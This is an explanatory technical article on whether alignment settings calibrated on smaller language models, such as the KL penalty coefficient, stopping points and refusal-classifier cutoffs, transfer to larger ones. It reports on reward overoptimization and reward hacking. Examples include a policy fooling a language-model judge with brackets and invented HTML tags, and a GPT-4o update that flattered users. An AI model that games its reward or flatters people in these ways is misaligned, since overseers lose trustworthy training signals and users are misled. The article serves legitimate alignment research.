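# Alignment settings and safety thresholds calibrated at one model scale

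## What is tuned, and why on smaller models

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers build one in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a large body of text, and post-training turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Developers find several post-training settings by trial, such as how strongly to hold the model near its starting point, when to stop training, and at what score to refuse a request. Trials on a large model are expensive, so developers often run them on a smaller or weaker model and reuse the best value on the large one. As of late 2026, few studies have checked whether that value still works well for the large model.

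### From a pretrained model to a deployed one

The standard recipe took shape when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of assistants with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. A frozen copy of a model fine-tuned this way is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses. The model in training, called the policy, starts out identical to the reference policy and then moves away from it.

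Next the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that the contractors would prefer. During reinforcement learning, the policy produced responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm made the policy more likely to produce the kinds of response that scored well.

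There are simpler ways to use preference data. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. For mathematics and code, many recent recipes replace the reward model with a checker, such as a set of unit tests. Lambert, in the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, says such rewards are much less prone to exploitation. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, even when the reasoning is invented.

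Once the model is in service, developers often add a classifier, a second model that scores requests or responses for harm. Software then blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold.

### Measuring drift from the reference policy

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved. For each possible response, take the natural logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability, then average over responses, weighting each by the probability that the policy now gives it:

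$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. Training moves the policy to 90% for A and 10% for B. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If training had left the policy unchanged, the divergence would be zero.

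The measure is asymmetric. If the reference policy gives A 99% and the policy splits evenly, the divergence is 1.61 nats; if the two are swapped, it is 0.64. The penalty is largest where the policy puts probability on responses to which the reference policy gave almost none. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this property as the intuition behind using this direction of the measure. There are far too many possible responses to list, so in practice developers sample some from the policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

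Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses, even though it changes no parameters. The resulting KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and about 5.9 for best-of-1,000. A KL budget is the most divergence a developer allows a policy.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The reward model only approximates what developers want. Its score, which training increases, is the proxy reward. The gold reward is the standard that the proxy approximates, ideally careful human judgement.

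Human judgement is expensive to collect, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and used that model to label 100,000 comparisons. On most of those they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The stage where the gold reward falls is overoptimization, and the curve was regular enough for them to fit a formula to it. However, the gold reward came from a language model of the same family as the proxies, trained on the same kind of data, so human judges may disagree with a reward model sooner, or in other places.

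Severe overoptimization is easy to spot in a model's output. Lambert lists as signs repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in an absurd answer. Mild overoptimization is harder to spot because the reward, the only metric the developer sees, is still rising.

### Weights, stopping points and cutoffs

The numbers that developers tune fall into three kinds, and they fail in different ways.

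Weights in a training objective set how much one goal counts against another. The most important is the KL penalty coefficient, λ (many papers write it β). With it, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy reward}] - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If response A in the earlier example scores 1 and response B scores 0, moving from 50% to 90% on A raises the expected reward by 0.40 and adds a penalty of 0.37λ. At λ = 1 the gain barely exceeds the penalty, and at λ = 2 the penalty is larger. A λ that is too high therefore keeps the policy near its starting point and loses most of the benefit of the reward model. When Ouyang and colleagues raised λ to 2.0, a hundred times the default, the reward dropped sharply. If λ is too low, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model, as *From Approximation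 to Emergence* (2026) describes. The penalty limits that damage by limiting how far the policy can move, but it does not fix the reward model, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Some current recipes, mostly those built on checkable rewards, set λ to zero.

A stopping point is the training step, or the KL divergence, at which optimization halts. If optimization stops too early, the policy misses possible improvement, and if it stops too late, the gold reward has already begun to fall. The peak can't be seen during an ordinary run because nobody measures the gold reward at every step. The n in best-of-n is also a setting of this kind. Weights and stopping points can have similar effects. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, raising the weight λ had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping sooner,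 though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their other training settings.

A cutoff is the score above which software blocks or refuses a request or a response. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake, which are called false refusals. In an invented example, a classifier screens 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. More than half of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. Lowering the cutoff until recall reaches 98% and the false positive rate reaches 5% would block eight more harmful requests and 396 more harmless ones. A lower cutoff therefore lets less harm through but makes the product more irritating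 to use.

Deployed systems work at the strict end of this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage Anthropic system that ran for a month in shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A first probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system's refusal rate was 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. The first cutoff can be loose because a harmless query flagged there only gets a second check. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the whole system's false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%.

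The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, does not fit neatly into any of these groups because every form of training has one. It also interacts with λ, so it is better to tune them together.

### Why developers search on small models

Finding a good value means training the model many times, and each run takes more compute as the model grows. Ouyang and colleagues tried fewer learning rates on their largest model. For fine-tuning on demonstrations, they tried seven at 1.3 and 6 billion parameters but five at 175 billion. For the models from which reinforcement learning started, they tried five at the smaller sizes and three at 175 billion. They used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, partly because a 175-billion one was unstable to train and partly because it would have required much more compute. Their reinforcement learning objective also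 included a weighted term that kept the policy good at ordinary text prediction. On the 1.3-billion model, weights of 20 or more reversed the drop in standard benchmark scores that reinforcement learning had caused, and they judged that a weight of 27.8 seemed to work well at sizes up to 175 billion.

That is reasonable engineering, but a value that works at every size may still be some way from the best value at any of them. Checking this takes a full search at each size. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran one for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with some extra runs on Llama models. The work took 11,849 hours on Nvidia H100 processors (8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation), even though 14 billion parameters is a modest size in 2026.

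Those evaluations used language models as judges. Human judges cost more, and they disagree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. Differences between neighbouring settings also tend to be small. Estimating how often judges prefer one model to another to within two percentage points takes around 2,400 independent comparisons, and a search over a dozen settings needs that many for each. Less expensive substitutes can mislead. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest validation loss (the training objective measured on data held out from training), it performed on average about halfway between the best and worst settings in the grid.

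So the search for settings happens on the small model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, treats full-scale search as infeasible and lists reliable transfer from small proxy models as an open question.

### What transfer would require

A setting transfers if the value found best on one model is near the best value on another. This can happen because the best value stays the same, or because it changes predictably enough to correct for. Even when the best value changes, quality may vary so slowly around it that being off by a factor of two makes almost no difference.

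Mahadik and colleagues use what they call regret to measure how much is lost when a setting chosen on a small model is applied to a large one. Regret places the result on a scale from 0, the best result of any setting tried on the large model, to 1, the worst. The combination of learning rate and λ that did best at 1.7 billion parameters had a regret of 1 at 4 billion, making it the worst of the nine combinations they tried at both sizes.

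This result is striking, but I would not rely on it too heavily. Each combination had only one training run, so chance may have changed the order of those with similar results. Regret is also a relative measure, so it can reach 1 even when all nine results are close together. The choice of settings still matters, because at 4 billion parameters the worst ones in the full grid left the model worse than it was before DPO.

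"A larger model" can also mean several things. The policy may have more parameters. The reward model may have more parameters, which changes how good a proxy it is. Or the policy may be more capable at the same size because of better data or longer training. Gao and colleagues varied policy size and reward model size separately. In ordinary development the two tend to change together, and then nobody can tell which one changed the best value of a setting.

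Capability at a fixed size is the hardest of these to isolate, and parameter count is a poor guide to it. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The comparison measured how well the models followed instructions on customers' prompts, and the larger model may well have had abilities it did not show. Still, the result means that tuning a setting on a model of similar size is only a weak guarantee that it will work on another.

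Wang and colleagues argue that a more capable policy searches harder and finds more of the reward model's errors, so an error that was harmless with a weak policy becomes serious with a strong one. This is a plausible reason to expect trouble when settings tuned on smaller models are used on larger ones. However, they offer it as a hypothesis to organize the literature, and it does not predict how much any particular setting should change.

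A setting or threshold that was right for a weaker model may be wrong for a stronger one, especially if some capabilities appear suddenly. Developers may not notice the error until training is over or the model is in use.

At least one alignment problem in a full-scale model was found only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything a user told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* reports that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics. The update was to a single model, and there is no sign that a setting was carried up from a smaller one, so the episode is a precedent for late discovery but not for the cause.

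## The KL penalty coefficient

The KL penalty subtracts λ points of proxy reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. This coefficient has the most complete theory of any post-training setting, and the theory suggests why a value found on one model may not suit another. The effect of λ depends on its size relative to how much the proxy reward varies between responses, and that variation depends on both the policy and the reward model.

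### The optimum, and why training rarely reaches it

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward minus λ times KL divergence has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here R(y) is the proxy reward of response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For the earlier prompt with two equally likely responses, where A scores 1 and B scores 0, the optimum gives A a probability of 62% at λ = 2, 73% at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 0.5.

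Real prompts have a vast number of possible responses, so it helps to assume a shape for their rewards. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(R/λ) leaves its width alone and slides its centre up by σ²/λ. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², which gives

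$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the optimal policy is 2 nats from the reference policy. If σ falls to 0.7 and λ stays at 0.5, the optimal policy is only 0.98 nats away, about half as far. Restoring the distance to 2 nats requires lowering λ to 0.35.

σ can change between a small model and a large one. A more capable policy may answer a prompt well nearly every time, which bunches its scores together. A larger reward model may be more confident in its preferences, which spreads scores out. These effects push λ in opposite directions, and a developer who scales up both models at once can't predict which will be larger.

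By this formula, the λ values developers use in practice are tiny. At λ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the optimum is 5,000 nats from the reference policy, and its average reward is 100 standard deviations above the reference average. No language model produces responses like that. A policy that always gave the same response would have a divergence equal to minus the log probability of that response under the reference policy, perhaps a hundred nats for a short answer. The bell curve stops describing the rewards long before 5,000 nats, and training normally ends long before then too.

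So at these values λ slows the policy down but never balances the reward. In the bell-curve case, the best reward available at a divergence of d nats is σ√(2d) above the start, and the next nat adds about σ/√(2d). At 10 nats with σ = 1, that is 0.22 points. A λ of 0.01 cancels less than a twentieth of this gain, while a λ of 0.2 would cancel almost all of it. With a small λ, how far the policy moves depends mainly on the number of steps and the learning rate, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts much like stopping earlier. A small λ can still help, probably because some drift earns no reward to offset the penalty.

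DPO uses the same λ and has the same problem. The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward, so λ times the log of the ratio between their probabilities equals the reward, up to a constant. DPO therefore trains the policy's own log-ratios to predict which response people preferred. Under the standard preference model, a response that people prefer 73% of the time has a reward about 1 point higher than the alternative. At λ = 0.01, the log-ratios of the two responses would have to differ by 100 nats to express that preference. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried λ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and found 0.01 best for DPO, with three passes over the data. The log-ratios in their models probably did not come near a gap of 100 nats, and 0.01 is a good value only for roughly that much training.

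### What developers used

Published values for preference training differ by a factor of twenty.

Ouyang and colleagues published a sweep for InstructGPT and found that values between 0.01 and 0.02 worked best. When Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it set λ to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion ones. It published no sweep and gave no reason for the difference. The lower value for the larger models doesn't clearly show that λ should fall as the policy grows, because Meta had also fine-tuned the smaller models on selected responses from the 70-billion model, so they began reinforcement learning from a different kind of reference policy. Meta also trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and stopped early based on held-out prompts, so λ was not the only limit on drift.

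Ivison and colleagues give the best evidence on reward model size. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 against reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. In pilot experiments they tried KL coefficients (λ) of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, and settled on 0.05 with the smaller reward model and 0.0325 with the larger one, because a lower λ helped only with the larger one. Their explanation is that a better reward model is harder to overoptimize, so the policy can safely drift further from the reference model.

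I find this plausible, but the experiment leaves room for other explanations. Ivison and colleagues tried no λ above 0.05, so the best value for the 13-billion-parameter reward model may be higher still, and the true gap wider. They also did not rescale the rewards, so the change in λ may only reflect a difference in reward scale. If the larger reward model's scores were 0.65 times as spread out as the smaller one's, then 0.0325 and 0.05 would put the optimum at the same divergence. If both had the same spread, the optimum with the larger reward model would be at about 2.4 times the divergence. They did find their runs quite robust to differences in the output range of reward models, which counts somewhat against the reward-scale explanation.

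Final performance averaged over the 11 benchmarks rose modestly, from 62.2 with the smaller reward model to 62.8 with the larger. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

They then reused these settings on a different policy, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3. With the 70-billion reward model, the average rose from 61.3 before reinforcement learning to 65.8 after it, so the settings were usable there. But another run with the same reward model and a different mix of training prompts ended at 58.9, below the starting point, and its average on reasoning benchmarks fell from 58.6 to 40.6. The same change of prompts had lowered the 13-billion policy's average by only 0.4 points. They did not repeat the search at 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether λ, the prompts or instability caused the collapse.

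More recently, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy to follow instructions and found that λ = 0.1 worked best among five values. The last column below gives the divergence at the bell-curve optimum, assuming σ = 1.

| Policy | λ | Basis | KL at optimum (nats) |
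|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.01–0.02 | published sweep | 1,250–5,000 |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | no published sweep | 5,000 |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | no published sweep | 20,000 |
| TÜLU 2 13B, 13B reward model (Ivison and colleagues) | 0.05 | four values tried | 200 |
| TÜLU 2 13B, 70B reward model (Ivison and colleagues) | 0.0325 | four values tried | about 470 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (Ackermann and colleagues) | 0.1 | five values tried | 50 |

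This table can't show how the best λ changes with model size, because its rows also differ in reward scale, response length, training algorithm and length of run, each of which can shift the best λ by itself.

### Whitening and KL controllers

Reward whitening removes some of the dependence on scale. The training code subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so σ is always about 1 and λ is in units of standard deviations. Meta whitened Llama 2's rewards partly to balance them against the KL penalty. Ivison and colleagues compared PPO implementations, and only their own did not whiten rewards.

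Whitening does not fully solve this problem. The bell-curve formula uses the spread in reward among the reference policy's responses to one prompt, but whitening uses the spread across a batch. A batch contains many prompts, some of which score higher than others whatever the response, and its responses come from the current policy. If training makes the responses more uniform and halves the raw spread within a batch, whitening scales up the remaining differences twice as much as before, which has the same effect on the optimum as halving λ. The KL penalty can therefore weaken during a run even when λ is held constant, and by a different amount for each model.

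A KL controller instead adjusts λ automatically to reach a target divergence that the developer picks. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used at OpenAI in 2019, the code measures the KL divergence after each batch, computes the relative error against the target, and limits that error to plus or minus 20%. It then multiplies λ by one plus a tenth of the error. If the policy has drifted too far, λ rises by up to 2% per batch, and if it has barely moved, λ falls by up to 2%. Halving λ takes at least 34 batches, so the controller can't respond quickly to a sudden change in divergence.

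With a controller, changes in σ matter little because λ adjusts to compensate, so the setting that has to transfer is the KL target. OpenAI's 2021 book-summarization project did something similar by hand, choosing λ ad hoc so that the divergence fell within a desired range. For WebGPT, a 2021 question-answering system, OpenAI set the smaller models' KL budgets using evaluations of the 175-billion-parameter model. This is the reverse of the usual direction, so it doesn't show that a small model's budget would have suited the large one. According to Ivison and colleagues, most implementations since then have gone back to a fixed λ.

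### Response length

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences of its tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). A typical PPO implementation subtracts λ times the log-ratio at every token but adds the proxy reward only once, at the last token. A longer response therefore adds more penalty but no more reward.

If the policy drifts by an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 2 nats and a 1,000-token answer has 20. At λ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 for the short answer and 1.0 for the long one. If a good answer earns 1 point, the penalty on the long answer cancels the entire reward. For a 20,000-token reasoning trace with the same drift, λ would have to be 0.0025 to bring the penalty down to 1 point.

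Developers can easily overlook response length when they reuse λ on another model, because length often changes along with everything else. If the larger model writes longer answers, the old λ constrains each token more tightly than before. A fixed KL target has the same problem unless the developer sets it per token.

The effect of λ may also depend on where the code applies the penalty. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. Their code put the penalty into the reward for PPO and into the training loss for GRPO. A λ of 0.01 visibly changed the outcome under PPO but had much less effect under GRPO, and they suspect the placement of the penalty is the reason. A λ from one codebase may therefore be a poor guide in another,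 even for the same model.

### Resetting the reference policy

A developer can also keep λ unchanged and use reference resets. Every few hundred steps, the current policy becomes the new reference policy, so the penalty drops to zero and then builds again as the policy drifts.

In theory, repeated rounds of training, each using the previous round's result as the reference policy, have the same effect as a smaller λ. The first round produces the original reference policy reweighted by exp(R/λ). The second reweights that result by the same factor, giving exp(2R/λ) relative to the original. After k rounds the exponent is kR/λ, which is the optimum for a single run with a coefficient of λ/k. Five rounds at λ = 0.3 should therefore produce the same policy as one run at λ = 0.06.

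Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training Pythia 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards of the two approaches were about equal, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. No fixed λ that they tried matched the resets. They also tried a decaying λ, dividing it by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third and so on, while keeping the reference policy fixed. This did better than a fixed λ but worse than resets.

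The gap was large for some models. Judged by the gold reward model, Pythia 1B beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with an ordinary penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. The 2.8-billion-parameter version without resets beat them 68.5% of the time. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement from resets to training long enough in each round for the policy to settle on a flat part of the reward landscape, where small changes in the parameters have little effect on the reward. They argue that the proxy reward is more accurate there, and they found that the reward model's prediction error fell as the gradients shrank.

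I would be cautious about treating resets as a general improvement. On the same task, they did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy (82.0% against 82.5%). On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets were slightly better than a plain penalty at 0.5 billion parameters, slightly worse at 1.5 billion, and worse by 3.6 percentage points at 3 billion. The extra gradient steps also take a lot of compute.

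Resets change which values of λ make sense. On Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues searched λ between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets, and between 0.03 and 0.08 without them. At λ = 0.3 and σ = 1, the bell-curve optimum is 5.6 nats from the current reference policy, a distance that a round of 200 steps could plausibly cover. A λ found with resets may transfer differently from one found without them, because it depends less on where the run stops. Nobody seems to have tested this.

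### Reasoning models without a penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that recent recipes with a checker as the reward have generally dropped the KL penalty. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, were trained without it, while Kimi K2's training kept it for stability.

The form of the optimum explains part of this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When λ is small, the optimum is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the correct ones scaled up proportionally. If the reference policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the KL divergence at that optimum is ln(1/p), which is about 1 nat when p is 37.5% and 3.5 nats when p is 3%. Perfect accuracy therefore needs only a modest shift from the reference policy. Even a λ of 0.05 would multiply the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one by e²⁰, or nearly half a billion.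 In theory, then, the penalty barely reduces accuracy, but it also has little divergence to prevent.

In practice, the KL penalty can lower accuracy because it slows training. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached 52.1% with no penalty and 44.2% at λ = 0.05. At 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty made almost no difference (72.9% without it, 72.4% with it). These results are weak evidence that one λ suits a larger model better than a smaller one, because λ was not tuned for this task. They took a conservative value from their preference experiments, which limited responses to 106 tokens, whereas GSM8K responses could run to 768. The penalty on the smaller model may have been too strong for answers of that length. The result at 1.5 billion also comes from a single run.

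Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on much smaller models that they had pretrained on known mixtures of maths text. On a 150-million-parameter policy, λ = 0 performed about as well as their default of 0.001, and at either value the policy quickly settled on answering in one particular format of Python code. At λ = 0.01, PPO also kept some answers in ordinary language, and accuracy on a single attempt was about the same. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct declined towards the end of training at the default λ but held steady at 0.01. A developer who measured only single-attempt accuracy would miss this effect.

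These recipes depend on the reward reliably checking correctness. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their GSM8K experiment with a language model as the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could see the correct answer. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With λ = 0.05, it reached 55.5%. The 0.5-billion policy did poorly either way (20.7% without the penalty and 24.2% with it). In one of these runs, the policy fooled the judge with piles of brackets and invented HTML tags.

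Even with a rule-based checker, the unregularized 1.5-billion-parameter policy had problems on a harder maths benchmark. After the first 250 steps, it kept improving a little on the easiest questions but got slightly worse on the hard ones.

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on gradient size, which performed better in all of these GSM8K comparisons. The new penalty has its own coefficient, though, which they had to tune for preference training just as they had tuned λ.

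### Sweeps across policy sizes

Since 2025, at least one group, Mahadik and colleagues, has swept λ across a wide range of policy sizes while searching for DPO settings. Because DPO doesn't use a reward model, their result doesn't show how λ should change when a policy trains against one. Another sweep varied regularization strength in online DPO, which trains on fresh responses from the policy.

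For reinforcement learning with a reward model, Ackermann and colleagues come closest to testing how the best λ changes with model size. They searched for λ separately at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on AlpacaFarm, but they report the best value only for 1.5 billion, and they tried just two values at 3 billion. The penalty helped at every size. Without it, the 0.5-billion policy ended where it had started, at a 12.8% win rate, and the best λ raised that to 16.9%. The 3-billion policy rose from 26.3% to 44.2% without a penalty and to 52.8% with one.

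The larger policy depended less on the penalty for its improvement. Its reward model was also larger, because each reward model started from the same point as its policy, and the 3-billion-parameter one trained on half as many preference pairs. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a stronger policy from that of a better reward model. The same problem affects Llama 2's two values.

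Zhao and colleagues pretrained policies of 150 million and one billion parameters on the same mixture of text, so differences in pretraining data can't explain differences between the two. However, they compared values of λ only for the smaller policy. The comparison would have been worth making at a billion parameters too, because the smaller policy settled on Python code and the larger on ordinary language. A λ that keeps the smaller model's answers varied might therefore not do so for the larger.

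A sweep that answered the question would train policies of several sizes against the same reward model for the same number of steps, and record each policy's σ, response length and best λ. No such sweep appears to have been published. Without one, a developer moving to a larger policy can correct λ for reward scale and response length, which the theory covers, but has to guess at any other corrections.

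## The stopping point against reward overoptimization

A developer can also limit drift by ending the run, ideally when the gold reward peaks. Developers can't see this peak in an ordinary run, but they can calculate it from the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022. In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends exponentially on the ratio of two fitted coefficients, so a modest change in the reward model can move the best stopping point by a factor of two or three.

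### Two laws for gold reward

In the main experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels had no noise. The team trained the proxies on 90% of the labelled pairs and used the rest to measure validation loss. They excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than chance and did not fit the trend. The policy always had 1.2 billion parameters. The team optimized it against each proxy separately with PPO at λ = 0 and with best-of-n, then shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1.

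They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small movements KL grows with the square of the movement, so its root behaves like a distance. For best-of-n the curves fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning they fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both laws, α sets how fast gold reward rises with distance d, and β sets how fast the gains shrink as the policy moves away. The shrinkage grows in proportion to d with best-of-n but only with log d with reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning curve has a broader peak and falls more slowly.

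These are fitted curves with no derivation. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. They had more success with the best-of-n law, which correctly predicted a run at n = 60,000 after they had looked only at data up to n = 1,000.

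Other groups have since found the same pattern. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a different model family, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning law to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the fit suggests that the law describes something more general than PPO exploiting flaws in a reward model.

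### Where the peak lies

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so

$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

and the gold reward at the peak works out to βd*. Squaring d* gives the KL budget.

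With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning law peaks at d = e, or 7.4 nats, where the gold reward is 1.36. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to 20.1 nats and the gold reward there rises to 1.79, so reducing β by one fifth nearly triples the best budget. Lowering β again to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats.

The table gives the gold reward for each β at each of the three stopping points. The best value for each β is on the diagonal.

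| β | Stop at 7.4 nats | Stop at 20.1 nats | Stop at 106 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.12 | −1.72 |
| 0.4 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 3.09 |

Suppose a developer finds the 7.4-nat budget with the weaker reward model and keeps it after β has fallen to 0.4. The policy ends at 1.63 instead of 1.79, a loss of 0.16, or 9%. Stopping at 20.1 nats when β is 0.5 is the opposite mistake and gives a loss of 0.24, or 18%. At 106 nats, the policy with β = 0.5 is far worse than before training.

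The fraction of the gain lost by stopping at the wrong point depends only on r, the ratio of the actual d to the best d. The policy keeps a fraction r(1 − ln r) of the best possible gain. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses about 5% of the gain, stopping at twice the ideal loses about 8%, and stopping at 7.4 times the ideal loses all of it. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β, but the gain changes little near the peak. If the true β is 0.4, an estimate that is 10% off in either direction would put the best KL budget anywhere between 13 and 35 nats, yet stopping at either end would lose 5% of the gain or less. A several-fold error in the budget would lose much more, and the exponential in the formula for the best d makes such errors easy to make.

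With best-of-n, the peak moves much less, but it is also sharper. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 1 nat of KL to 1.56, so the best n rises from about 6 to about 12. Optimizing to twice the ideal KL loses 17% of the gain, and optimizing to four times the ideal loses all of it.

The stopping point shifts less when measured in training steps than in nats. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. Moving from 7.4 to 20.1 nats then takes about 65% more steps, but only if the learning rate and everything else that affects the speed of drift stay the same.

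### Why gold reward turns down

Both laws predict a peak in gold reward when β is positive, but overoptimization doesn't always produce one. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, gold reward keeps rising indefinitely even though some of the optimization only selects for noise. They interpret this selection for noise as lowering α. They attribute β mainly to the policy leaving the region where the reward model had training data, for instance by writing ever longer answers because longer ones had usually been better. They don't expect their experiments to capture a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model, in which case the law might not hold at all.

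*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) takes the noise argument further for best-of-n. Best-of-n selects from the top of the ranking, and at n = 64 about half of all winning responses come from the top 1% of proxy scores. Whether gold reward falls therefore depends on how good those top-scoring responses really are, which depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

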